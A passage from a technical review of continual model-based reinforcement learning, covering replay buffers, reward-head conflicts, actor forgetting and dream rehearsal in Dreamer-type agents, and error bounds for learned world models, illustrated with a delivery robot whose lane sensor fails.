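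In another test, the agents went through the six games twice, with half the usual training each time. Between finishing a game and returning to it, ARROW lost 0.081 and DreamerV3 lost 1.121. After the second pass, ARROW's scores were typically 2.45 times as high as after the first. Alyahya and colleagues suggest that practising several games together improved the world model, or that the first pass was too short to learn some of the games.

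### Related tasks, reward scales and full buffers

The researchers also tested ARROW and DreamerV3 on six variants of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs towards a coin. The variants change the background, graphics or camera, but not the goal. In the default order, ARROW forgot less than DreamerV3 (0.154 against 0.416), but DreamerV3 had the higher final score (0.847 against 0.672), although the results overlapped between runs. In the reversed order, ARROW forgot less and also had the higher final score (1.121 against 0.888). Old recordings matter less when tasks are this similar, because practice at one variant also helps with the others.

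ARROW needs the rewards from different tasks to be on similar scales. A good score is about 90 in Boxing and about 109,000 in Crazy Climber, so the researchers multiplied Crazy Climber's rewards by 0.001. When reward scales differed by a factor of about 100, the agent learned only the game with the larger rewards. If the delivery robot received a reward of 100 for each pallet and 1 for each step of lane-keeping, it might similarly neglect its imagined street driving. The researchers chose the scales using separate training runs on each game. The robot's engineers should likewise measure typical lane-keeping returns before the sensor fails.

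The long-term buffer also has a fixed size. With 60 equally long tasks instead of six, it would hold eight or nine chunks of each, and with enough tasks it would hold too few.

### When two objectives reward different things in the same place

One reward head can learn the right reward for each task without a task label if the tasks look different, as a street and a warehouse do, or Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man. *The Effectiveness of World Models* states the assumption that different tasks have no states in common. The delivery robot breaks this assumption if it stays on the street when its lane sensor fails, because the old recordings then contain lane-keeping scores and the new ones contain speed scores for the same bends.

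If nothing marks which score is which, a single reward head has to fit both. Suppose a share p of the training samples for some manoeuvre have the old reward and the rest have the new one. The head minimises

$$p\,(r_{\text{old}} - \hat r)^2 + (1-p)\,(r_{\text{new}} - \hat r)^2$$

and the best single prediction is the weighted average

$$\hat r = p\,r_{\text{old}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

The latent state can't resolve the ambiguity. It summarises past images and actions, and these look the same under both objectives.

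Applied to the tight bend from earlier, the formula gives these predictions:

| Line through the bend | Lane-keeping | Speed | Prediction, half old samples | Prediction, a quarter old | Prediction, none old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Close to the marking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| Across the marking | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

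When half the samples are old, the predictions equal the scores under equal preference weights, and the robot drives close to the marking. This is a good compromise, but nobody chose it, and the robot can no longer do either task separately. An ordinary buffer eventually contains no old samples, so training for speed completely overwrites lane-keeping.

Under ARROW's arrangement, old experience would have a share of one quarter after two equally long tasks, because it would make up half of the long-term buffer and none of the short-term buffer. At that share, cutting across the marking has the highest predicted reward. The buffer's contents therefore act as preference weights, which shift as the robot collects more experience.

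The table assumes that the robot drove all three lines equally often under both objectives. More likely, it mostly stayed in the middle when lane-keeping was rewarded and mostly cut across once speed was rewarded instead. The head would then predict a reward near 1 for both of those lines and would have few samples for the line between them.

*The Effectiveness of World Models* includes a small experiment with this kind of conflict. A DreamerV2 agent trained for a million steps in FourRooms, a MiniGrid world of four connected rooms. The researchers then moved the goal, leaving the walls and starting position unchanged, and trained the agent for another million steps. In three of the four runs shown, the agent learned to reach only one of the two goals. In the fourth, it switched between solving and failing each task. The agent sees only nearby squares, so both tasks probably look identical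 until a goal comes into view. Keeping the old experience did not help here, and in some runs it may have prevented the agent from learning the new goal.

### Outdated rewards in the buffer

Two studies examined the reward head more directly, using a reward that changes in only one place. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained a simulated arm to reach for two targets. At first, one target gave a reward of 4 and the other 2. Then the reward at the better target fell to 1, and the agent trained while confined to a small zone around that target. It should have learned to go to the other target from everywhere else, using what it remembered about the rest of the space.

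DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier agent with a similar world model, both failed. When the agents kept their old experience, DreamerV2's reward head overestimated the reward at the changed target. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with experience from random behaviour, the head predicted that reward correctly but was wrong everywhere else. Wan and colleagues call this a dilemma, since a large buffer keeps outdated rewards and a small one loses rewards that are still correct.

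*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with DreamerV2. With a large buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the changed target. The formula gives this value, the average of the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1, if half the samples there are out of date. With a small buffer, the model correctly predicted about 1 but had completely forgotten the other target.

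Their solution is to forget locally. When the agent stores a new sample and already has enough nearby samples, it deletes the oldest of them and leaves the rest of the buffer alone. The agent measures distance with a network that learns, from random behaviour at the start of training, to give similar codes to states one action apart. With this buffer, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet adapted almost perfectly. In a simpler task where a car climbs a hill, a Dyna agent, which also learns with a world model, needed only about 30,000 stored samples to adapt. The same agent with an ordinary buffer failed to adapt even when it kept all 4.5 million samples.

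For DreamerV2 and PlaNet, the method deletes only the outdated reward and can keep the images and actions around it. This is designed to let the world model keep learning how the arm moves from the old sequence, without training the reward head on the deleted reward.

This suits a revised reward but not a missing one. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues state that in their test only the current task matters. If the delivery robot used their buffer after its lane sensor failed, each new trip through a bend would delete old lane-keeping scores for that bend. The buffer cannot distinguish an outdated score from one that is still correct but measures something else.

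### What labels and separate heads solve

Engineers can avoid the averaging by recording which objective each score belongs to. The world model then has one reward head per objective, and each head trains only on its own scores, as in CORe3's reward model. For cutting across the marking, the lane-keeping head learns 0 and the speed head learns 1, whatever the mix of recordings. The share of old samples still affects how often the lane-keeping head trains, but no longer changes its target value. A single head that takes the objective's label as an input could do the same.

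The robot's engineers can easily add such labels, since they know which sensor produced each number. Continual-Dreamer and ARROW use no labels so that they can work when nobody announces a change of task. In the experiments with ARROW, the lack of labels did little harm because the Atari games look different from one another and the CoinRun variants all reward reaching the coin.

The actor and critic need the label too. Without it, a single actor would have to choose the same action for the bend whichever objective counts, even if both reward heads were accurate. *The Effectiveness of World Models* cites two remedies from earlier research: a separate policy head for each task, and a value function that takes the goal as an input. For the delivery robot, the preference weights can serve as the goal input. At each imagined step, the world model predicts both rewards, and the actor practises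 with many weightings.

Some manoeuvres still have no lane-keeping score. If the robot first took the fast line close to the marking after its sensor failed, the recordings contain its speed score and images from which the world model can learn how the robot moves. But the lane-keeping head has to estimate the score for that line from slower driving, and no stored reward can correct a mistake.

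## Why the policy can forget what the world model remembers

With old recordings and a separate reward head, the robot's world model can keep predicting lane-keeping scores long after the sensor has failed. But the robot may still drift out of its lane, because a different network, the actor, steers it. Researchers working on Dreamer-type agents have mostly assumed that the actor stays good if the world model stays accurate. Alyahya and colleagues explain ARROW's retention this way, but they measured only game scores, and a low score can come from a bad model or a bad actor.

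Gurp Nijjer tested the parts separately in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*. A DreamerV3 agent learned four MiniGrid tasks in turn: opening a locked door with a key (DoorKey), finding the gap in a wall (SimpleCrossing), finding the gap in a strip of lava (LavaGap), and walking through two connected rooms (MultiRoom). Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, and touching lava ended the episode with no reward. Nijjer never cleared the replay buffer, so the world model could keep training on every task. A run passed if the agent's average return at the end was at least 0.6 on each task.

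All three runs failed because the agent did not preserve its skill on SimpleCrossing, despite a complete record of that task. Its final scores there were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, while it kept about 0.96 on DoorKey, 0.94 on LavaGap and 0.80 on MultiRoom. Replay did help, since in a two-task test without it the first task's score fell from 0.96 to 0.00, 0.27 and 0.12.

### Probing each part of the agent

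On SimpleCrossing, the reward head did not show the forgetting that Nijjer had predicted. The test measured the difference between the head's average predicted reward at steps where the agent succeeded and its average at steps without reward. At the end of training, this difference was 99%, 106% and 101% of its value just after the agent had learned the task. The head also worked in the places where the weakened actor now went. The difference there was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on selected episodes, and the head predicted no false rewards in failed episodes.

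Predictions of when an episode ends held up equally well, scoring between 0.95 and 1 at every stage.

The critic's average estimate on old states rose from 0.84 to 0.91, which Nijjer counts as retained knowledge. But a critic should estimate what the current actor will earn, and by then the actor was earning between 0.25 and 0.51 on SimpleCrossing. The critic therefore probably overestimated the value of the SimpleCrossing states, unless most of them were close to the goal.

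None of these probes directly measured how well the model predicted the next state. The evidence on that point is indirect and comes from retraining the actor inside the model.

### What happens to a frozen actor

Freezing the actor did not prevent forgetting in Nijjer's two-task test without replay, where the frozen actor's score on the first task fell to 0.00, 0.00 and 0.07. The actor's input is the latent state, and further training changes how the world model encodes each situation. For example, a frozen lane-keeping actor may have learned to steer left when it receives a certain code. After a year in the warehouse, the encoder might produce that code for a shelf. To keep a copy of a Dreamer-type policy, engineers therefore have to copy the encoder and the recurrent network along with the actor.

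Replay slows this drift but doesn't stop it. Nijjer measured how strongly a frozen actor still preferred its old actions when the final world model encoded the old situations. The margins were 4.5 and 2.7 on two of the more stable tasks and −0.25 on SimpleCrossing. The reward head avoided the problem because it kept training as the codes changed.

Freezing the world model instead prevented the agent from learning anything new, because the actor learns only from imagined experience, and the frozen model could generate that experience only for the first task. Nijjer stopped that experiment after one run.

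A more careful version kept one frozen actor per task and added a router, which compared the encoded image with the average code for each task and chose the matching actor. Three of five runs passed. The router chose almost perfectly in offline tests, so the weak point was the stored SimpleCrossing actor, which scored 0.62 on average with a spread of 0.13. That is so close to the pass mark that two of the trained agents changed between pass and fail when Nijjer retested them. A frozen actor also can't improve after it is saved.

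### Relearning a skill in imagination

If the world model still holds what SimpleCrossing requires, it should be possible to retrain the actor without the environment. Nijjer froze the final world model of each four-task run and retrained only the actor, using imagined rollouts starting from stored SimpleCrossing states. One version used Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning. The other trained the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined rollouts, ranked by the model's reward and value predictions.

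Leaving aside a term that keeps the actor's choices varied, both methods minimise a loss of the form

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and differ in the weight w_t on each imagined action. In reinforcement learning, the weight is the imagined return minus the critic's estimate, so it can be large, small or negative. In imitation, it is 1 for every action in the best quarter of the rollouts and 0 for the rest. Suppose the robot imagines eight ways of continuing from a point near the lane marking, and the best two steer back. Imitation makes those two sets of actions more likely and ignores the other six. Reinforcement learning adjusts the actor on all eight, and an error in the critic's estimates changes the size of each adjustment and sometimes its direction.

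Reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, even after 20,000 updates. One actor reached 0.84 but fell back to 0.38, one never exceeded 0.57, and one collapsed to zero and also lost another task. Imitation passed the recovery mark of 0.75 in all three runs, after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates, without harming the other tasks. The agent took no new steps in the environment, so the frozen model must have predicted movement well enough for the agent to practise in it.

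Under imitation, the actors' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85. Two of the three started above the passing score of 0.6, so "lost" is a strong word for the actors' state before imitation.

It is also unclear why reinforcement learning failed, since the agent had first learned SimpleCrossing that way. Nijjer lists three possible causes but has tested none. The critic's optimism may mislead the actor, the updates may be so erratic that they disturb other skills, or long training on changing tasks may make a network harder to train by reinforcement. The first cause would fit the critic's rising estimates, but the imitation method also used those estimates to rank rollouts, so an optimistic critic could have harmed both methods.

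### Dream rehearsal

Nijjer's main method applies the same imitation throughout training, so that the actor never drifts far. It alternates ordinary training with rehearsal:

1. Train the whole agent on the new task for 2,000 environment steps.
2. Draw states from the stored episodes of one earlier task, and encode them with the current world model.
3. Let the current actor run for 15 imagined steps from each state.
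4. Score the rollouts and train the actor to imitate the best quarter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each earlier task has had 50 updates.

With four tasks, this adds about 15% to the computation, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The results on the four-task sequence were:

| Method | Runs that passed | Average final score on SimpleCrossing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 0 of 3 | 0.37 |
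| Frozen actors and a router | 3 of 5 | 0.62 |
| Imitating stored real episodes | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Dream rehearsal | 3 of 3 | 0.82 |

The agent receives no task labels, but someone has to know when the task changes because the procedure stores each task's episodes separately. Nijjer also used the true rewards of old tasks to decide when to start a new one. The switch happened once the agent had scored at least 0.6 on every task so far in three consecutive tests, or after 150,000 steps. The test scores were not used to train the agent, but the owners of a robot with a dead lane sensor could not run these tests.

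The third row of the table shows the simplest alternative to imagination. The buffer already contains successful episodes, and the actor can copy their actions directly. To keep the comparison fair, Nijjer gave this method the same number of updates and left out episodes with almost no reward. Dream rehearsal's advantage over this method on SimpleCrossing was 0.13, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.24.

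That interval is weaker evidence than it appears, because resampling only three differences between paired runs (0.238, 0.073 and 0.082) produces an interval that runs from the smallest to the largest. A standard t-interval for the same numbers runs from about −0.10 to 0.36. The more persuasive evidence is that the worst run with dream rehearsal (0.751) beat the best run with copying (0.743), although chance alone would separate the two groups this completely one time in twenty.

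Training on imagined rollouts could plausibly work better than copying recordings, because recordings of a robot that drives well contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. An imagined rollout follows the current actor, so it includes the mistakes the actor makes now, and the agent can select the rollouts that correct them. But copying takes less computation per update and passed every run, so engineers with good recordings could reasonably start with copying.

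Nijjer then added four more tasks, after checking that the agent could learn each one alone. All three runs passed all eight tasks, and the lowest score on any task was 0.74. Nijjer expected that spreading practice over more tasks would cause failure, but it didn't. Nijjer ran no other method on the eight-task sequence, so these runs show only that dream rehearsal still works at that length.

Nijjer produced all of these results alone in about three weeks on a single workstation, using small grid worlds and one task order for each sequence length. The plans written before each experiment, the code and the data from 31 runs are public, so others can check the work easily. The method keeps all the raw experience, so it would not help a robot whose owners have to delete its street recordings.

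### Choosing which imagined rollouts to copy

Dream rehearsal can train an actor to fail if the actor copies the wrong rollouts. In the first version, LavaGap's final scores were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.73. All three passed, but replay alone had kept the score at about 0.94, so rehearsal made the actor worse at this task.

The first version scored a rollout by adding its discounted predicted rewards to the critic's estimate for the last state. LavaGap episodes last about ten steps, so 99.7% of the 15-step rollouts continued past the end of the episode. A world model can keep producing states after an episode ends, but it has never trained on such states, so its reward and value predictions for them are meaningless. The scores still included those predictions, and between 10% and 38% of the rollouts that the actor copied ended in lava.

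An obvious correction, multiplying each reward by the predicted probability that the episode continues past that step, creates the opposite problem. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the correction removes the reward for reaching it. A rollout that does not reach the goal keeps its high value estimate and scores higher than one that does.

Nijjer's *realized-first* rule ranks rewards that the agent has already achieved in imagination above rewards that the critic merely expects. Let c_k be the predicted probability that the episode continues after step k. The probability of reaching step t is the product of the earlier ones,

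$$p_t = c_0\, c_1 \cdots c_{t-1}$$

and the score of a rollout of H steps is

$$S = R + B + p_H\,\gamma^H V(s_H), \qquad R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} p_t\,\gamma^t r_t$$

where r_t is the predicted reward and V is the critic's estimate. R is the reward achieved within the rollout, and B is a bonus of 10 that a rollout gets only if R exceeds 0.3. The reward at the final step of an episode counts in full, because p_t includes only the steps before it. Everything after that counts for nothing.

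Suppose the policy is trained on three imagined rollouts of four steps each, with γ = 0.9. The first reaches the goal at its third step and earns 1, and the critic then gives the meaningless last state a value of 0.1. The second enters the lava at its second step, but the model then predicts a spurious reward of 0.6 at the fourth step and a final value of 0.9. The third wanders without reward and ends in a state the critic values at 0.9.

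| Rollout | First version | Weighted by survival | Realized-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.81 + 0.07 = 0.88 | 0 | 10 + 0.81 = 10.81 |
| Enters the lava | 0.44 + 0.59 = 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanders | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The first version prefers the lava and the second prefers wandering. Only the realized-first rule puts the goal at the top.

Nijjer used an offline check to catch the second error before a full training run. The check generates rollouts from stored states, labels each one a success or failure by its predicted outcome, and measures how often a scoring rule ranks a success above a failure. On a long task, the survival-weighted rule did so 0.4% of the time and the realized-first rule 100%. The perfect score is limited evidence, because the labels and the rule both rely on the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicted a gap in the lava, the check would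 not reveal the error.

Tests in the real environment are better evidence. After the rule changed, scores on LavaGap stayed above the pass mark in 95%, 100% and 67% of later tests, up from 27%, 19% and 42%. Final scores averaged 0.88, still slightly below those of replay alone.

The rule suits tasks with one reward at the end. A lane-keeping robot instead earns 1 at every step, so even a rollout that leaves the lane after one step exceeds the threshold of 0.3. All rollouts would then get the same bonus, so only the other two terms would affect their ranking. The engineers would have to raise the threshold or rely on the sum of rewards.

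### Similar results on robot arms

Three papers from October 2026 support parts of this account with much larger models. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a world action model, the kind of network that REGEN uses, on sequences of robot-arm tasks. After the model had forgotten a task, it still generated plausible images of it, but its actions no longer worked. The same network produced the images and the actions, so knowledge of how a scene should develop can outlast the ability to act even without a separate actor.

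Fang and colleagues also ran into a version of the first scoring failure. Their model couldn't detect when a task was complete, so its generated demonstrations continued with aimless movements that the robot then learned. They used a vision-language model to cut each demonstration at the point of completion, and discarded demonstrations whose actions didn't match the images. Average success across four sets of simulated tasks was 12.5% without replay, 70.4% with raw generated demonstrations, 92.7% with corrected ones and 94.6% with real ones.

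Selection also improved the generated data in *RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a second network to infer each action from the images before and after it, and rejected demonstrations where the inferred action differed too much from the generated one. When they ran the generated actions in a simulator, 44.0% of all demonstrations succeeded, compared with 76.9% of those that passed the check.

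Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, rehearse behaviour without any reward. They freeze a large pretrained policy and train a small network that steers it. While this network learns a new task, a frozen world model generates rollouts of the old tasks, and a penalty keeps the network's outputs on the states in those rollouts close to what they were before. This method can't improve an old skill, as Nijjer's imitation can, but it doesn't require judging which rollouts are good.

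In a sequence of eight new simulated tasks, forgetting was 8.3 percentage points with this rehearsal, 78.3 without it, and 11.6 with stored full recordings of the old tasks. Tharwat and colleagues kept only about 400 starting images, compared with 59,000 images for the recordings. Applying the penalty to the starting images alone left forgetting at 52.5 points, so the rehearsal had to cover states from the whole task.

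Tharwat and colleagues' results also limit what one can conclude from Nijjer's recovery test. On another benchmark, with a more accurate world model, they trained the steering network by reinforcement learning entirely in imagination. Average success on the task being trained rose from 63.7% to 79.8%. Reinforcement learning inside a frozen world model can therefore work well, at least with the extra term they used to keep actions close to the original policy's. But when they trained one network by reinforcement learning on all eight tasks together, it reached only 67.3%, compared with 74.8% for learning the tasks in turn with rehearsal. This fits Nijjer's view that imitation is the steadier way to keep a skill the agent already has.

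### Why ARROW's actor kept its skills

ARROW's actor learns only by reinforcement in imagination, with no separate step to rehearse old behaviour. After training on six Atari games in sequence, it still kept more than half of its single-game level. Its skills also didn't collapse and recover during training. Its lowest score on each earlier game averaged 0.546 in the default order and 0.500 in the reversed order, compared with −0.249 and −0.222 for DreamerV3.

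The studies disagree partly because they report results differently. Nijjer counts a run as failed if the agent does poorly on even one task, whereas ARROW reports averages. The four final scores under replay alone average about 0.77, which suggests good retention but obscures the low score on SimpleCrossing. In both studies, then, reinforcement learning on replayed experience preserved most of what the agent had learned.

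Differences between the tasks could also matter. Many Atari games award points throughout, so a short imagined rollout often contains a reward. In MiniGrid, the only reward comes at the goal, so a 15-step rollout that doesn't reach it depends entirely on the critic. Atari games look very different from one another, while the MiniGrid tasks share the same walls, floor and goal square, so a change to the actor for one MiniGrid task may easily affect another.

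The mix of old and new data may also explain the forgetting. ARROW draws half of its training samples from a buffer that represents all games evenly. If Nijjer's agent sampled evenly from everything it had stored, a task it learned quickly would supply few samples later on. The final scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this caused the forgetting.

Nobody has yet run ARROW's buffer on Nijjer's four tasks, or tested ARROW's reward head and actor separately on a game where its score fell. Either experiment would show whether a better mix of recordings is enough to protect the actor. Alyahya and colleagues suggest combining ARROW with the imitation penalty from CLEAR, which would rehearse the actor directly.

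### Rehearsing the critic

Most methods that rehearse behaviour in actor-critic agents don't hold the critic to its old estimates, because doing so has tended to lower performance. Wołczyk and colleagues let the critic adapt freely to the current task, arguing that the agent uses it only to train on that task. They acknowledge that letting the critic forget is controversial, since it has to start from scratch if an old task returns.

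A DQN has no actor, so rehearsal has to preserve its values. Poole and colleagues store states and actions from earlier tasks with the value estimates the network gave them, and penalise any later change:

$$L_{\text{rehearsal}} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q(s_i,a_i) - Q_i^{\text{stored}}\right)^2$$

Here N is the number of samples in the batch and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the basic version, the agent collects samples at the end of each task and applies the penalty from the second task onwards. If the agent has learned a task badly when it collects the samples, it stores bad estimates and the penalty preserves them.

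Poole and colleagues made three changes. The agent collects samples throughout training, regularly replaces the stored estimates for the task it is currently learning, and applies the penalty as soon as it has any samples. They tested this in MiniHack, on five versions of a room where the agent has to find a staircase. The later versions add darkness, monsters and traps, and the last combines them all. The agent went through the sequence four times. These are average returns over the whole of training, from ten runs:

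| Method | Plain room | Room with every obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without rehearsal | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| DQN with a buffer for one full cycle | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Basic value rehearsal | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Continuous collection only | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Continuous collection and refreshed estimates | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| All three changes | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Basic rehearsal did worse than no rehearsal in the plain room because some runs failed to learn that room at first and never recovered. Collecting samples continuously without refreshing their estimates did even worse, presumably because many of the estimates came from a network that had barely begun to learn. In two simpler games, flying between pipes and catching fruit, refreshing the estimates mattered more than starting the penalty early.

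The agent can refresh its estimates for a task only while it is training on that task and receiving its rewards. The delivery robot's engineers should therefore keep refreshing the stored lane-keeping values until the sensor fails, because any errors left at that point will become permanent targets. Poole and colleagues did not test actor-critic agents, so it is unknown whether the same penalty would reduce a critic's overestimates in a Dreamer-type agent, and whether reinforcement learning in imagination would then have recovered performance on SimpleCrossing.

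## How model error becomes lost competence

A robot that practises lane-keeping with predicted rewards gets better at earning high predicted rewards. Its competence at lane-keeping depends on how closely those predictions match the rewards the broken sensor would have given. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much return CORe3 can lose when the two differ.

### The loss from wrong rewards

Suppose that no predicted reward, for any objective, state or action, differs from the true reward by more than δ. Let π\* be the best policy under the true rewards and π̂ the best policy under the predicted ones. For any preference weights ω,

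$$\omega \cdot J(\pi^*) - \omega \cdot J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is the vector of true returns.

This follows from comparing any single policy's returns under the true and predicted rewards. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted rewards differ by at most δ at each step. The two returns therefore differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1−γ). The predicted return can be too low by this amount for π\* and too high by the same amount for π̂. Since π̂ has the highest predicted return, its true return is at most 2δ/(1−γ) below that of π\*.

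No smaller limit holds in general. Suppose the robot picks one of two positions on an endless road and stays in it as it drives. One position earns 0.8 per step and the other 0.6, but the model predicts 0.7 for both, so δ is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the true returns are 8 and 6 and both predicted returns are 7. Because the predictions are equal, the robot may pick the worse position and lose 2, which is exactly 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9).

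The limit can be useful for lane-keeping. In CORe3's worked example, the model predicted 0.78 for a manoeuvre worth 0.8. If its error never exceeded 0.02, the robot would lose at most 0.4 of a possible return of 10.

### When the limit gives no information

Now suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's limit on the loss is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. No policy can lose more than 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out complete failure.

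Complete failure is possible. Suppose the goal is one step away, and the model predicts a reward of 0.99 for reaching it and 0.01 for each step of wandering. The predicted return is 0.99 for going to the goal, but 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 for wandering forever. The best policy under these predictions never reaches the goal, although no prediction is off by more than 0.01. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the engineers would have to keep every error below 0.0005. Tasks with sparse rewards therefore need much more accurate models than lane-keeping, where the robot earns reward at every step.

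The theorem also limits the loss of weighted return, but a small loss there can accompany a larger loss on one objective. When lane-keeping has a weight of about 0.27, driving close to the marking on the tight bend earns nearly the same weighted reward as cutting across it. A tiny prediction error can then make the robot cut across, which lowers its lane-keeping reward from 0.8 to 0 per step but hardly changes its weighted return.

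The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The dynamics are correct. CORe3 satisfies this because the agent acts in the real environment.
- The agent finds the best policy for the predicted rewards. If its policy falls short of that by ε, the limit becomes 2δ/(1−γ) + ε. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, the reward predictions held up while the actor got worse, so most of the loss probably belonged to ε.
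- The error δ is the largest over all states and actions, including those the robot never visits. Engineers can't measure this for a robot with a camera. They can measure an average error on recordings, but the theorem gives no guarantee for averages.

The largest error can also overstate the danger. A model that overestimates every reward by 0.1 has a δ of 0.1, but on an endless road this raises every policy's predicted return equally, so the best policy stays the same.

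### Adding errors in the dynamics

A robot that practises in a learned model also relies on the model's predictions of movement. Lobel and Parr (2024) review and improve the standard bound for this case in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε_R be the largest reward error. Let p be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states. If D is the largest gap between the true and predicted returns of one policy, from any starting state, then

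$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D$$

The first term is the reward error at the current step. The second covers the misplaced probability, because one state's return can exceed another's by at most 1/(1−γ). The third is the gap that can arise from the next state onwards. Solving for D gives the standard simulation bound:

$$D \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

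A policy chosen with the model can lose up to twice this much, for the same reason as before.

With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 0.1 to the gap, while misplacing 1% of the probability can add as much as 0.9. With γ = 0.99, these limits rise to 1 and 99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast. A wrong reward affects one step, but a wrong movement puts the imagined robot in the wrong place, and all its later rewards may then be wrong too.

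Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound counts some errors repeatedly. It lets the model misplace a further share p of the probability at every step, even when that adds up to more than all of it. Their corrected version is

$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With γ = 0.99, p = 0.02 and perfect rewards, the standard bound is 198, although no return can exceed 100. The corrected bound is about 66. The error equals this bound if, for example, the robot always stays in its lane but the model predicts a 2% chance at each step that it leaves the lane for good. This small error at each step lowers the predicted return by about two-thirds.

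The same reasoning shows what happens during a 15-step rollout, the length used in Nijjer's experiments. After t steps, the true and predicted distributions of states still overlap by at least (1−p)^t. The table gives the largest share of probability that can be in the wrong place:

| Misplaced at each step | After 5 steps | After 15 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
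| 1% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 53.7% | 99.4% |

For a robot's position, it is more natural to measure errors as distances. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a limit for this case. If each prediction adds an error of up to Δ, and each step multiplies existing errors by up to K, the error after n steps is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

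If Δ is 1 cm, the error after 15 steps is at most 8 cm with K = 0.9, 15 cm with K = 1 and 72 cm with K = 1.2. Steering back towards the middle of the lane shrinks errors, so imagined lane-keeping may stay accurate for longer than an imagined skid.

These limits describe the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested a related bound in *On Training in Imagination* (2026), using 525 simulated combinations of environment, policy and model. The bound held every time, but it was typically 29 times the actual gap in one group of tests and 286 times in the other. In a few cases the gap came within 0.1% of the bound. The formulas are therefore more useful for identifying which errors can do damage than for predicting how much a particular model will do.

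Timor and colleagues also found that, in a synthetic control task, ten times as much data cut the squared reward error by a factor of about nine but the squared dynamics error by only 22%. This may be because a reward is a single number, while the next state has many dimensions. The result is encouraging for the delivery robot, which stops receiving lane-keeping scores when it loses the sensor but can keep collecting data on its own movement. However, the test used states of the same kind as the training data, and the robot's driving will change.

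### Short rollouts from real states

The usual way to limit accumulated error is to start each rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential version called model-based policy optimisation. The agent takes states from its replay buffer, runs the current policy in the world model for k steps from each, and trains on the results.

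They also derived a limit on the gap between the returns under this scheme and the true returns. Apart from a constant factor, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m$$

Here ε_π measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the current policy. Longer rollouts reduce the ε_π term, because more of the experience comes from the current policy, but they increase the ε_m term.

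With γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 16 imagined steps if the model's error is 0.02, and 7 if it is 0.05. If the error is above 0.1, the formula gives a best length of zero, which means not using the model at all. In general, the formula gives a length above zero only when the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy.

A more pessimistic version of the formula always gave zero as the best number of steps. It assumed that the model gets worse in fixed proportion to any change in the policy. Janner and colleagues measured this effect and found that models trained on more data stayed more accurate when the policy changed, which justified the less pessimistic version.

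*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) still uses branched rollouts but adapts their length to an estimate of where the model is accurate. It also points out that the buffer supplies both the model's training data and the rollouts' starting states. If a generator has to supply the first image instead, the rollout may start with an error.

An agent that uses short rollouts must still estimate the rewards that come later. In a Dreamer-type agent, the critic estimates the return after the last imagined step. For a robot that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, the critic supplies 86% of the return of a 15-step rollout. If the critic learned from wrong reward predictions, those errors affect the estimated return even when the rollout is short.

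*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that error accumulation matters less than is often claimed. Relative to the largest possible return, the simulation bound grows only in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and almost all methods that learn from single steps do at least as badly. It is harder to keep the one-step error small on the states that the current policy visits, and rehearsal makes this difficult because the policy keeps changing after the reward data stop.

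### Driving where the sensor never scored

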